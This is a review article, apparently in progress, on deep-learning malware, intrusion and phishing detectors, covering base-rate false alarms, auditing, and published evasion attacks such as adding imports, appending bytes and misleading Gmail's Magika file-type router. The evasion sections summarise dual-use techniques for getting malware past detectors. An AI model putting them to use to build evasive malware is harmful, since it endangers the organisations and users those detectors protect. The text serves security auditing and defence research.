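# Deep-learning detectors of malware, network intrusion and phishing: evasion, explanation and audit

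## What the detectors do and what an audit asks of them

Deep-learning detectors classify files, network connections, emails and web pages as malicious or harmless. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the settings of these units using a large set of examples. Security companies use these models in antivirus products, email gateways and network monitors, usually alongside older methods such as lists of known threats. The main tasks are detecting malware (malicious software), network intrusions and phishing, in which messages or web pages imitate a trusted party to obtain passwords or money.

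Unlike most other uses of machine learning, detecting malware, intrusions and phishing involves opponents who are trying to make the model fail. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious file or page until the trained detector classifies it as benign, while keeping it harmful. The scale is also unusual. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026), written by a group largely from the security company CrowdStrike, puts the load on deployed models at billions of items a day. No staff could examine that many by hand, so most verdicts take effect without human review.

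### One input, from raw object to stored record

The steps are much the same in every task. Software turns a raw object into numbers, called features, and the model converts them into a maliciousness score. If the score reaches a threshold, the detector raises an alert and may also block the object. An analyst looks at the alert and decides what to do, and the system stores a record.

Windows executables come in a format called Portable Executable (PE). A detector can examine one by running it in an instrumented environment (dynamic analysis) or by reading the file without running it (static analysis). Dynamic analysis takes more computing, and some malware detects the test environment and changes its behaviour there. For these reasons, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) used static analysis in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. Their network, MalConv, works on the raw bytes of the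 file instead of features chosen by people.

MalConv accepts up to 2 MB. According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), it pads shorter files with a filler symbol and truncates longer ones. The network first replaces each byte with a short list of numbers learned in training, because byte values have no natural order. The same value may represent a letter in one place and part of an instruction in another. The network then applies 128 filters, each a learned pattern, to successive windows of 500 bytes. It keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file (max-pooling), which reduces about 4,000 windows to 128 numbers. The last layers combine those numbers into a probability that the file is malware. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) examined a set-up with a threshold of 0.5.

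Max-pooling suits PE files because a programmer can rearrange their contents almost freely, so the detector has to recognize a pattern wherever it appears. The bytes that reveal malware may also occur only once, for instance where an attacker has injected malicious code into an ordinary program, and averaging over the whole file would obscure them. MalConv was trained on about two million files, which took a month on eight graphics processors. It reached 94.0% and 90.9% balanced accuracy (accuracy with malicious and benign files weighted equally) on two test sets from different sources.

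In the other common approach, people decide in advance which properties of a file to compute. EMBER, a public data set first released in 2018, made one such list standard. Its latest edition, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), covers 3.2 million files in six formats and reduces each to a vector of 2,568 numbers. These describe file size, header fields, the proportions of the file's sections, the presence of 76 telltale strings, details of the digital signature, and 88 kinds of warning that a parser may give when a file breaks the format's rules. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on each submitted file. Joyce and colleagues called a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did on a rescan at least 30 days after its first submission. Their benchmark models are LightGBM classifiers, which combine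 many decision trees and are not deep learning, but a neural network can use the same vector.

Network detectors start from packets, the small units in which computers exchange data, and usually group them into flows. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu, Koshovyi and colleagues, 2026) defines a flow as a sequence of packets with the same source and destination addresses, the same two ports and the same protocol. Most research uses a tool called CICFlowMeter to summarise each flow in about 80 statistics. The tool treats the direction of the first packet as forward and, according to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025), can compute sizes and counts for each direction separately. *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems Using Competitive Learning Techniques* (2023) defines statistics such as the duration of the flow, its bytes per second and the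 longest gap between two packets.

A classifier then learns from labeled flows. The CIC-IDS2017 data set, for example, contains over 2.8 million labeled flows from five days of traffic, including benign flows and 14 categories of attack, according to *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026).

Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, objected to this way of training because a classifier learns to recognise the kinds of attack in its training set, and nobody can collect every kind. Their system learns only what normal traffic looks like. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress their input through a narrow middle layer and then try to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic rebuilds normal traffic well but strange traffic badly, so the reconstruction error (the square root of the average squared difference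 between input and output) can serve as the score. In the basic procedure, the software records the largest error during training, φ, and then raises an alert whenever an error reaches φ × β, where β is a sensitivity setting of 1 or more. Kitsune runs many small autoencoders and feeds their errors into a final one.

The drawback is that unusual activity is not the same as malicious activity. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) records an older worry about all self-learning systems of this sort, that an attacker may gradually teach the system that his activity is ordinary.

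Phishing detectors have a wider choice of inputs. Some read only the web address, as a string of characters, and pick up misspelt brand names or odd endings. Others parse the page's code for forms, scripts and links that lead elsewhere. A detector can also compare a screenshot of the page with well-known login pages, and give a high score to one that looks like a bank's but is on an unrelated domain. For email, the inputs are the wording of the message and the sender's details. A phishing page may look harmless in its code but be easy to recognise in a screenshot, and many products combine several inputs.

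Whatever the input, the score triggers the alert and can also rank the waiting cases. Raff and colleagues had ranking in mind for MalConv, because a full analysis of one program can take an analyst more than ten hours and the worst files should come first. A useful record of each case holds the object or its features, the score, the threshold, the model version and the analyst's decision. Many systems keep less. A hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) permanently identifies the file, but nobody can recompute a score from it.

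### Signatures, and why the field turned to learning

Older detectors use signatures, which are byte patterns, hashes or hand-written rules that identify known threats. Heuristics add rules about suspicious behaviour, such as a program changing certain system settings. Both methods are fast and need little computation, and the person who wrote a rule can say exactly what it matches. The survey *Toward Robust Malware Detection* (Huynh, Huynh and Trinh, 2026) still calls them the first line of defence in production systems.

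A signature usually covers one small family of malware and misses a new program that does the same thing in different bytes. Raff and colleagues started from this problem in the MalConv paper, when millions of new samples were already appearing every day. Classical machine learning helped, but experts had to design the features and maintain them as attackers adapted. Parsing is also difficult, because attackers often break the file format's specification on purpose. A network that learns from raw bytes avoids this work.

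Some evidence also suggested that MalConv makes better use of additional training data than a model built on byte n-grams, which are exact short sequences of bytes. When Raff and colleagues increased the training set from 400,000 files to two million, MalConv's accuracy on the test set least like its training data rose by 5.9 points, while the n-gram model's fell by 4.4. An n-gram also stops matching if an attacker changes a single byte of it.

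It is less clear how much deep learning has improved detection. Huynh and colleagues find that it often beats classical methods on accuracy and dominates research benchmarks. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes a shift from convolutional networks like MalConv to Transformers, the architecture behind large language models. But Raff and colleagues (2026) argue that static analysis has gained far less than computer vision or language processing. A Transformer compares every element of its input with every other, so its memory use grows with the square of the input's length, and a program can be billions of bytes long. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because they also report that Transformers do poorly on web addresses, which are short. For network traffic, Wu and colleagues report that supervised deep networks have the highest published scores, but they chose a lighter method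 that needs no labels because labelled traffic is hard to get in a working telecoms network.

A deployed product normally combines signatures, heuristics and one or more learned models, so testing the neural network alone does not test the whole product.

### Why a small false-positive rate is still large

Suppose an organisation's detector processes 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious events, and its false-positive rate, the share of benign events it wrongly flags, is 0.1%. Each day it raises 99 true alerts and, from the 999,900 benign events, about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of the alerts that reach the analysts are real.

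The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With *p* for the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate:

P(malicious, given an alert) = *p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

Because *p* is tiny, *f* governs the result. Raising detection from 99% to a perfect 100% moves the share of real alerts from 9.0% to 9.1%. Lowering the false-positive rate changes everything:

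| False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection in 2000, using an even lower base rate of two intrusions a day, affecting 20 of a million log records. He found that even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate as low as 0.001% for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. Published detectors have higher false-positive rates than that. In the EMBER2024 paper, Joyce and colleagues report that their main benchmark model catches 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, and they note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. If the 1% rate carried over to the stream of events above, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

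Analysts have to check these alerts. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, uses a figure of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, the 1,100 alerts would take about 92 hours, a full day's work for eleven or twelve analysts, who would spend nearly all of it on false alarms. He calculates that a detector that judges single packets on a large network would require about 37,000 analysts per shift. That is an extreme case, and he concedes that flow-based data is less of a problem.

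People disagree about how many false alarms are tolerable. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a machine-learning detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, which they traced to the base rate. They still advised against tuning the false alarms away, because analysts can sift through extra alerts and a missed attack is worse. Axelsson feared that operators who see mostly false alarms will start to ignore all alarms. His evidence came from power stations, paper mills and ships because he lacked experiments in computer security, but it suggests that we can't assume analysts will keep sifting through the alerts.

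The base rate also makes some familiar measures misleading. In the example, a detector that never raises an alert classifies about 99.99% of events correctly, while one that catches 99 attacks out of 100 classifies about 99.9% correctly. Erbacher concludes that accuracy is useless here. He also found that papers calculate the "false alarm rate" differently. Some divide false alerts by all benign events, which gives 0.1% in the example, and others divide them by all alerts, which gives 91%. Anyone checking a vendor's claim needs to know which formula the vendor used.

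### Audit, robustness and interpretability

In an audit, someone who does not run the detector examines whether it does what its owner or maker claims and whether outsiders can reconstruct its decisions. Audits differ in who conducts them and what the auditors can access.

Staff from another part of the same organisation carry out an internal review. They can usually get access to the model, the logs and the people, though they share an employer with the team under review. A contractor carries out an outside assessment, or a customer does so to test a vendor's claims. Their access depends on the contract and may be limited to sending files and reading verdicts. In a supervisor's inspection, a regulator uses legal powers to check whether the organisation meets its duties, and may demand records covering months of decisions. A post-incident inquiry starts with a single event, such as a breach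 that the detector missed or a false alarm that shut down a legitimate program, and traces it back to a particular verdict.

That last task is difficult because detectors change. Defenders retrain them as malware and ordinary software evolve, and Raff and colleagues (2026) warn that retraining a classifier on attacked examples can make it fail on inputs it used to get right. An investigator who runs an old file through the current model may therefore get a different verdict, and can't check the original one without the old version of the model or a full record of its output.

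Robustness is one of the two properties that matter most in all of these examinations. It is the degree to which a detector's verdicts stay correct under a stated set of attacker changes. A detector may withstand extra bytes at the end of a file but fail when the attacker compresses the whole program, so an auditor learns very little from the word "robust" without a list of changes.

A detector that scores well on ordinary test data can do much worse on evasive malware. EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal at first missed. Joyce and colleagues tested their benchmark model on these files using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises, over all thresholds, how much malware a model catches and what share of its alerts are real (1 is perfect). The model scored 0.57, compared with 0.997 on the ordinary test set. Part of the drop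 comes from the lower share of malware, which was half of the ordinary test set and only about 2% of the evasive one. But the same model scored 0.90 on malware families absent from its training data, where malicious files were rarer still, so the evasive files are also harder to detect.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its input to its verdict. The detectors above differ in interpretability more than a reader would expect from their scores. An analyst can read a single EMBER feature, such as a self-signed certificate, but can hardly follow hundreds of trees that combine 2,568 features. Kitsune's error measures how far traffic departs from normal but doesn't explain why. MalConv was designed to have some explanatory power, and its max-pooling lets an analyst trace a verdict to at most 128 stretches of 500 bytes, which an expert must then interpret.

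Raff and colleagues point out that analysts with hundreds or thousands of alerts can confirm a true one faster if they can see what triggered it, and that they must know how an intruder got in before they can close the gap. Milani Fard (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis*, gives regulatory and audit requirements as further reasons for explaining detections. *SAGEGAN* (2026) cites recent surveys that argue predictive performance is not enough if nobody can audit a model's behaviour.

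An auditor therefore asks whether a detector's verdict would hold against someone trying to change it, and whether anyone can check why the detector gave it. A detector can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. For example, if a signature is a file's hash, anyone can quickly verify a match, but an attacker can evade it by changing one byte of the file.

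## Evasion as a search under constraints

Any change to a file defeats a hash match, but most single changes barely move a learned detector's score, so an attacker has to search for a combination of changes that lowers the score far enough and leaves the attack working. Researchers first studied this problem in spam filters. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the field to the mid-2000s and to work on "good word" attacks, in which a spammer pads a message with words typical of legitimate mail.

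### The attacker's problem

Write *z* for the malicious object, φ for the procedure that computes its features, *f* for the function that turns those features into a score, and τ for the threshold. The attacker looks for a sequence of permitted changes, *T*, such that

*f*(φ(*T*(*z*))) < τ

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, call a detector robust against a given set of changes if an attacker cannot use those changes to bring any program that scores τ or more below τ.

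Suppose a linear detector, which adds up one weight for each feature present, checks four yes/no features. Features A and B are common in malware and have weights of 2.0 and 1.5. Features C and D are common in legitimate software and have weights of −1.0 and −0.8. The threshold is 2.5. A piece of malware has A and B. The attacker can't remove either without breaking the malware, but can add C and D.

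| Features in the file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3.5 | Alert |
| A, B, C | 2.5 | Alert |
| A, B, D | 2.7 | Alert |
| A, B, C, D | 1.7 | Passes |

Adding C alone brings the score to exactly 2.5, which still triggers an alert, so the attacker must add both features. The altered program does all the harm that the original did. The attack relies on the negative weights, because adding features to a monotonic detector's input could never lower the score.

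With a threshold of 1.7 or less, the detector would flag every working variant available to this attacker. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, calls the set of working variants of a program that a detector wrongly passes the "feasible evasion set", and points out that it can be empty. The lower threshold would cause false alarms, though, since a legitimate program with feature A alone scores 2.0.

Rullo also argues that no fixed number of attempts can guarantee success against every detector, even when an evasive variant exists. Two optional features give only four combinations, which an attacker can easily check, but thirty give over a billion. For the same reason, an attack that fails within its allowed number of attempts doesn't prove that the detector is robust.

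### Why a small change is the wrong limit

Much of the theory of evasion comes from image recognition, where researchers usually require the attacker's altered image to lie within some small distance ε of the original. This limit makes sense for images because a person must still see the same thing. It sometimes makes sense in security as well. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent email containing a slightly altered bank logo, which the customer still recognises but the spam detector does not.

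People don't usually look at a program's bytes before running it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that a file that is still malicious after 1,000 changed bytes is still valid malware. An attacker can also rewrite any amount of text inside an HTML comment without changing the page a visitor sees. Nasr and colleagues still count changed bytes, as a rough measure of an attack's difficulty and a way to compare defences.

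The main constraint on evasion is that the attack must still work, and what this requires depends on the task. Malware must run and do its damage. Network traffic must obey its protocol, and the features of a flow depend on one another. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that packet counts constrain byte counts, so changing the two independently can produce records that no real flow could generate. A phishing page must still deceive a person, but the attacker builds the page and chooses its address, and so controls most of the features directly.

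Researchers can write some of these limits into the search. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) expresses them as inequalities, such as a minimum value for one feature or a maximum ratio between two others.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) attacked a linear Android malware detector called DREBIN and a hardened version, Sec-SVM, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They assumed full knowledge of both detectors. Sec-SVM forced them to change more features, but every malicious app that their software altered without a technical error evaded the detector it was meant for. The apps altered to beat Sec-SVM also had much the same overall statistics as those altered to beat DREBIN. The researchers concluded that counting changed features had overestimated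 the strength of the defence.

### Turning altered features into a real object

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for an attack on real objects:

- Available transformations: the attacker must have an automatic way to make the change. Often this means adding content but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: the object must still do what the attacker needs. Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically.
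- Plausibility: the object must look genuine to someone who inspects it, which usually takes human judgement to confirm.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive ordinary clean-up, such as the removal of unused code, before the detector computes its features.

Preprocessing can undo many published attacks. One attack added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares which permissions the app needs, but a defender can remove permissions that the app never uses. Another inserted system calls that do nothing, which a defender can filter out of the record of the program's behaviour. To avoid this weakness, Pierazzi and colleagues copied working code from benign apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that are always false at run time but static analysis can't easily resolve. The copied code never runs, so the malware behaves as before.

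An attacker who knows which features to change may still not know how to build a file with the new values. Computing features discards information, so an attacker cannot simply reverse the calculation. *REPLICANT* (2026) calls this the inverse mapping problem. Many files can share one set of features, and *Tarallo* (2025) notes that some sets correspond to no executable. Images pose less of a problem, because an attacker can usually trace the effect of each pixel through the network and change that pixel directly.

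The difficulty of evasion also depends on the features the detector uses. If it counts keywords in a PDF file, the attacker can raise a count by inserting the keyword. Byte n-grams are harder to control, since one inserted byte changes several overlapping sequences.

A change can also add unwanted features. A new system call, for instance, needs valid parameters and may need an extra library. Pierazzi and colleagues call these by-products side-effect features and write the final features as **x** + **δ** + **η**, where **x** is the original features, **δ** the intended change and **η** the side effects. If the detector in the example had a fifth feature, E, with a weight of 0.9, and the only available code containing C also contained E, the score would be 2.6 instead of 1.7, and the detector would still raise the alert. Side effects can also help the attacker, but it is hard to predict whether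 they will. Pierazzi and colleagues estimated them by first inserting each piece of code into a minimal app, and discarded pieces that moved the score toward malicious overall.

They also proved that a real attack exists only if some permitted change to the features alone would get past the detector. The converse holds if the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value, which is rarely possible with software. An auditor therefore learns more from a failed attack on the features than from a successful one, if the search was exhaustive. Such a failure shows that no real file can get past the detector, provided that the assumed limits don't exclude anything an attacker can actually do. After a successful attack, the auditor still doesn't know whether anyone could build a file with those feature values.

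### Gradient, query and transfer attacks

Attackers differ in how much they know about a detector. A white-box attacker knows its training data, features, learning algorithm and trained weights. Even the "zero knowledge" attacker in Pierazzi and colleagues' scheme knows roughly what kind of features the detector uses. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, has separate headings for white-box evasion, black-box evasion and the transfer of attacks between models.

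A gradient attack needs the most knowledge. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes with each feature. The attacker takes a step that lowers the score, returns to the permitted region if the step went outside it, and repeats. For a linear detector the gradient is the list of weights, so an attacker who knows them can choose C and D without testing anything. In a neural network the gradient differs from one input to the next, and the attacker has to compute it by working back through the layers. Yes/no features don't allow small steps, so the attacker picks the permitted change that best matches the score-lowering direction given by the gradient.

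According to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this method requires a fully differentiable model whose structure and weights the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues know of very few cases in which real attackers have used it to do harm.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes a gradient-based attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors' features were counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the linear detectors missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions.

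Neural networks seemed much more robust at first because their scores were nearly flat far from the threshold, which gave the search no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each malicious file towards known benign ones, and the attacks succeeded much more often. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have overestimated the networks' robustness.

Query attacks need only the detector's answers. The attacker submits altered versions of a sample, keeps the promising ones and alters them again. Genetic algorithms automate this with random mutations. Seeing the score helps a great deal. In the four-feature example, an attacker who sees scores learns from one query that adding C cuts the score from 3.5 to 2.5. An attacker who sees only verdicts gets "malicious" for C alone and for D alone, and sees no progress until trying both. Deployed models often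 give only the verdict.

Attackers may also be unable to make many queries. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks using PDF files, cautions that genetic search may not suit an attacker with limited time, computing power or access to the target. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) write in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* that operators increasingly limit the rate of queries, log them and watch for suspicious patterns.

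In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, finds a file that evades it and tries that file on the real detector. The attack works to the extent that both models make the same mistakes. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detector was trained on, and their attacks succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge of the detector. The test favored the attacker, who knew the features and model type and could query the real detector to label the 100 files. But the files' true labels worked about as well, so the queries made little difference.

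Some attacks use no gradients, queries or substitute model. Ennaji and colleagues studied industrial networks, where detectors often compute features over fixed time windows. Their attacker changes only the timing of the attack's own packets, so that some fall into a neighbouring window and the features of both windows change. The attacker has to guess the window length but needs no access to the detector. Detection got worse for flows with enough packets and hardly changed for the rest. An attack that used queries succeeded more often but needed many queries per window.

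### One organisation or everyone

A targeted attacker can tune material to get past one organisation's detector. One success may be enough, so the attacker can spend a long time on a single file and stop at the first variant that passes. The main risk is that repeated attempts will show up in the target's logs. Sometimes the attacker can tune the material elsewhere. Gmail, for example, used a file-type model whose weights Google had published.

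An attacker who sends the same file to thousands of organisations meets many detectors, with different models and thresholds. The altered file in the example, with its score of 1.7, gets past a threshold of 2.5 but not one of 1.5. A mass attacker therefore wants a wide margin. Biggio and colleagues also argue for driving the score as low as possible, because a slight change to the threshold can stop a file that barely passes. The mass attacker can tolerate failure against most targets, but once one defender identifies the file and shares its hash, others can easily block every identical copy.

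Automation blurs the difference between the two. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) points out that reverse-engineering a defender's model exposes the features that matter to it, which an attacker can exploit at scale. Pierazzi and colleagues' software usually took less than 100 seconds to insert code into an app, and never more than about 33 minutes. They consider "adversarial-malware as a service" a realistic threat. Such a service could produce a different file for every target, so the hash of one would not match the next. But their timings assume full knowledge of the detector, which a service that had to evade many commercial products would seldom have.

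## How malware detectors are evaded

Although the weights of a commercial detector are usually secret, program file formats are public, so anyone can find out which parts of a file can be changed without affecting the running program. Whether a change lowers the detector's score depends on what the detector reads.

### What can change in a working program

A raw-byte detector such as MalConv reads many bytes that have no effect when the program runs. A PE file has unused regions between its parts, and Windows will normally run a program with extra data appended to it.

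Bytes added to the end of a malicious file can lower MalConv's score, even though the malicious code still triggers the same filters. Because of max-pooling, the added bytes can raise a filter's response but can hardly lower it. But according to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, which used MalConv as one of its three target models, the score depends on evidence of benign byte sequences as well as malicious ones. Added bytes that resemble legitimate software can therefore outweigh the malicious code. They have no effect if the file already fills MalConv's 2 MB limit, because the network doesn't process anything past that point. Another of the competition's targets was a version of MalConv with no negative weights, which prevents added bytes from lowering the score in this way.

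*Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji et al., 2018) presents an early attack of this type, which uses MalConv's gradient to choose the bytes to append and leaves the original code unchanged.

Detectors that read computed features respond to other changes, such as added imports. Windows programs call operating-system functions to do things like open a file or a network connection, and each program lists the functions it needs in an import table. An attacker can add functions to the table that the program never calls, but removing one that it does call would break the program. Adding a function that office software often imports and malware rarely does lowers the score, as features C and D did in the earlier four-feature example.

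An attacker can also change a PE file's sections, the named blocks that hold its code and data. In an example from Anderson's *Bot vs. Bot* (2017), simple structural changes, such as renaming a section, lower a file's score from 0.95 to 0.49 without affecting its behaviour. A year later, in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson and his colleagues automated the search for such changes with software that learned by trial and error which sequences got real files past a detector.

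*Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work of this kind. In 2021 Demetrio and colleagues published GAMMA, which injects content from benign programs into malicious ones and balances the chance of evasion against the amount of content added. Another well-known method, MalGAN, adds features to the detector's input, but its developers never showed how to turn the altered features back into a working program.

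Android apps are easier to alter in one respect, because adding a permission or component to an app's manifest takes one line and doesn't interfere with what the app does. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse and colleagues used this to attack neural networks trained on the DREBIN data set of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. They used the gradient to find which new manifest entries would most change the network's verdict, and added those.

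The attacker had many features to choose from. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) counts 545,333 yes/no features in the DREBIN data, about 300,000 of them from the manifest, while the average app has only 48. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) reports a success rate of more than 63% for the attack.

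Grosse and colleagues inferred from the kind of change they made that the altered apps would still work. *HashTran-DNN* (2018) checked this more directly by repackaging 496 altered apps for each of four attacks and running them in an Android emulator. The benchmark used in *DeepTrust* (2025) has separate tracks for altered features, altered apps and drift, which is the gradual change in the apps a detector has to classify.

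### Adding imports to Windows malware

Most evasion attacks only aim to get a file classed as benign, but Dautartas and colleagues tried to make a detector mistake malware for a particular kind of legitimate software. They collected 3,799 Windows executables, of which 678 were malicious and the rest were office, development, multimedia, security or administration tools. For each file they recorded which of 2,713 system functions it imported. Their detector combined four classifiers by a weighted vote and recognised 87.5% of the malware.

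The researchers first used a model trained only on legitimate software to find which category of it each malicious file already resembled most, so that fewer imports would have to be added. Part of the detector consisted of decision trees, which have no gradient, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the detector and used the imitation's gradient to train a generator. For each file, the generator ranked the missing imports by how much they would help the file pass as the chosen category. The attacker added the highest-ranked imports and removed nothing.

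The researchers compared the generator with two simpler methods, one that added the most common imports of the chosen category and one that added imports at random. The table gives the share of malware that the detector still recognised, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Imports added | Chosen by the generator | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
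| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 58.8% | 77.4% | 87.1% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

Adding random imports had almost no effect, so the choice of imports matters much more than their number. The generator outperformed the list of common imports because it chose different imports for each file. With 20 added imports, 99% of the files that evaded detection were classified in the intended category. However, the results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 imports.

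Dautartas and colleagues gave the attacker generous access in their test. They assumed that the attacker knows the features and has suitable training data but does not know the detector's weights. They also trained their imitation network on the detector's full set of probabilities for every training file, which an attacker who sees only verdicts would not have. They report the detector's accuracy and recall but not its false-positive rate, so the detector is hard to compare with a product that has to keep false alarms very low.

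They then added 50 imports to each of ten real malicious files, using a method designed to keep the original function calls working, and submitted both versions to VirusTotal. On average, 48.7 of about 71 antivirus engines flagged the originals and 22.3 flagged the altered files. The researchers had not trained the attack against any of these engines, so it appears to have transferred to them successfully.

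It is unclear how much of the drop came from the choice of imports, because the researchers report no comparison with files rebuilt using random imports. Rebuilding a file gives it a new hash and may break a signature match, whatever the imports are. Twelve engines still detected even the most successful of the ten. The researchers also note that monitoring a program while it runs could catch malware that passes a static check.

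### Gmail's file-type model

Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, Google's open-source neural network that identifies a file's type but doesn't judge whether the file is malicious. Gmail receives too many attachments to run its most advanced scanners on all of them. It first runs a fast signature check, and then one or more classifiers, including Magika, identify the file's type and send it to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as one for PDF documents or Windows programs. Google says Magika's accuracy lets specialised scanners examine 11% more files.

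A file-type classifier such as Magika can be used to choose which scanner checks a file. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as another type of file, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs, and the attacker doesn't need to evade the one that is.

The version of Magika in the study reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of each file, then assigns the file one of 113 types. Its developers had said publicly that they did not design it to withstand attack, but Gmail adopted it because it identified many important file types more accurately than older tools.

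The production model had the same weights as the public one at the time, so Nasr and colleagues could make a white-box attack. They adapted a search method that other researchers had developed to attack language models. It uses the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tries replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. At first they ignored whether the altered files would still open. On 1,130 files, ten of each type, changing 5 bytes misled Magika in about 90% of cases.

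They then limited the search to bytes that can change without damaging a file, such as those in comments and descriptive fields, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Microsoft Office files. Changing 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases, and allowing more changes raised the success rate to 100%. Thirteen bytes are almost 1% of what Magika reads, even in a file of several megabytes.

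The 90% figure is how often the router made a mistake, and a misrouted file still has to get past Gmail's other checks. Nasr and colleagues tested the whole pipeline with Gmail's permission, using a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They had to remove its file extension because Gmail blocks or routes some attachments by extension. They also had to alter the file to mislead older file-type tools. Gmail delivered the PDF to a second account they controlled.

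The file opened normally in Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the recipient might have had to restore the extension first. The experiment showed that malware could get through the whole pipeline, but one successful file isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen. The researchers also didn't check that malware still worked in all the formats they tested, only in the proof-of-concept files.

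### The defence that Google deployed

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a private version of the model that would resist attacks developed on the public version. Retraining Magika with different random settings helped against an attacker who had only one substitute model. Changing 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% against a known model. But an attacker can train more substitutes and look for changes that mislead all of them, and these are much more likely to work on the hidden model too.

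The same strategy weakened several other defences. One used a different network design. Another kept secret which 1,536 bytes the detector read, but an attacker with up to 4,096 substitutes could raise the success rate above 90%. A third trained the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. Adversarial training, in which the model also learns from attacked files, protected against small changes but lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when training covered changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15.

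The defence that worked best scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of scrambling borrowed from AES, a standard encryption method that works on 16-byte blocks and normally applies many rounds. Full encryption would turn even a tiny change into a completely different block, leaving the network no patterns to learn. After one round, the network can still learn to identify file types. An attacker without the key can train substitute models only with other keys, and changes that mislead those substitutes seldom mislead the real model. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

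Nasr and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key. Attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google then deployed the defence in Gmail.

That is a large improvement on 13 bytes for 90%, but an attacker doesn't have to stop at 50 bytes. Most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 changed bytes within the first 2,048, and the researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker could use more of them. They found that even random changes can mislead the defended model if there are enough of them. The defence also doesn't protect against an attacker who obtains the key and weights, or who can make a very large number of queries. Nasr and colleagues' practical goal was to ensure that the router was no longer the weakest part of the system, and the deployed defence should be judged against that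 goal.

An audit limited to Gmail's malware scanners could have missed the problem, because every scanner might have performed well on the files it was built for while a malicious PDF went to the wrong one. An auditor therefore needs to identify every learned component that affects how a file is handled, including those that sort files or select them for closer inspection, and test the whole pipeline as well as its parts. The stored record should also show which scanner examined each file, so that an investigator who finds a "clean" verdict can tell whether the right scanner checked it.

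### Evidence from real products and attackers

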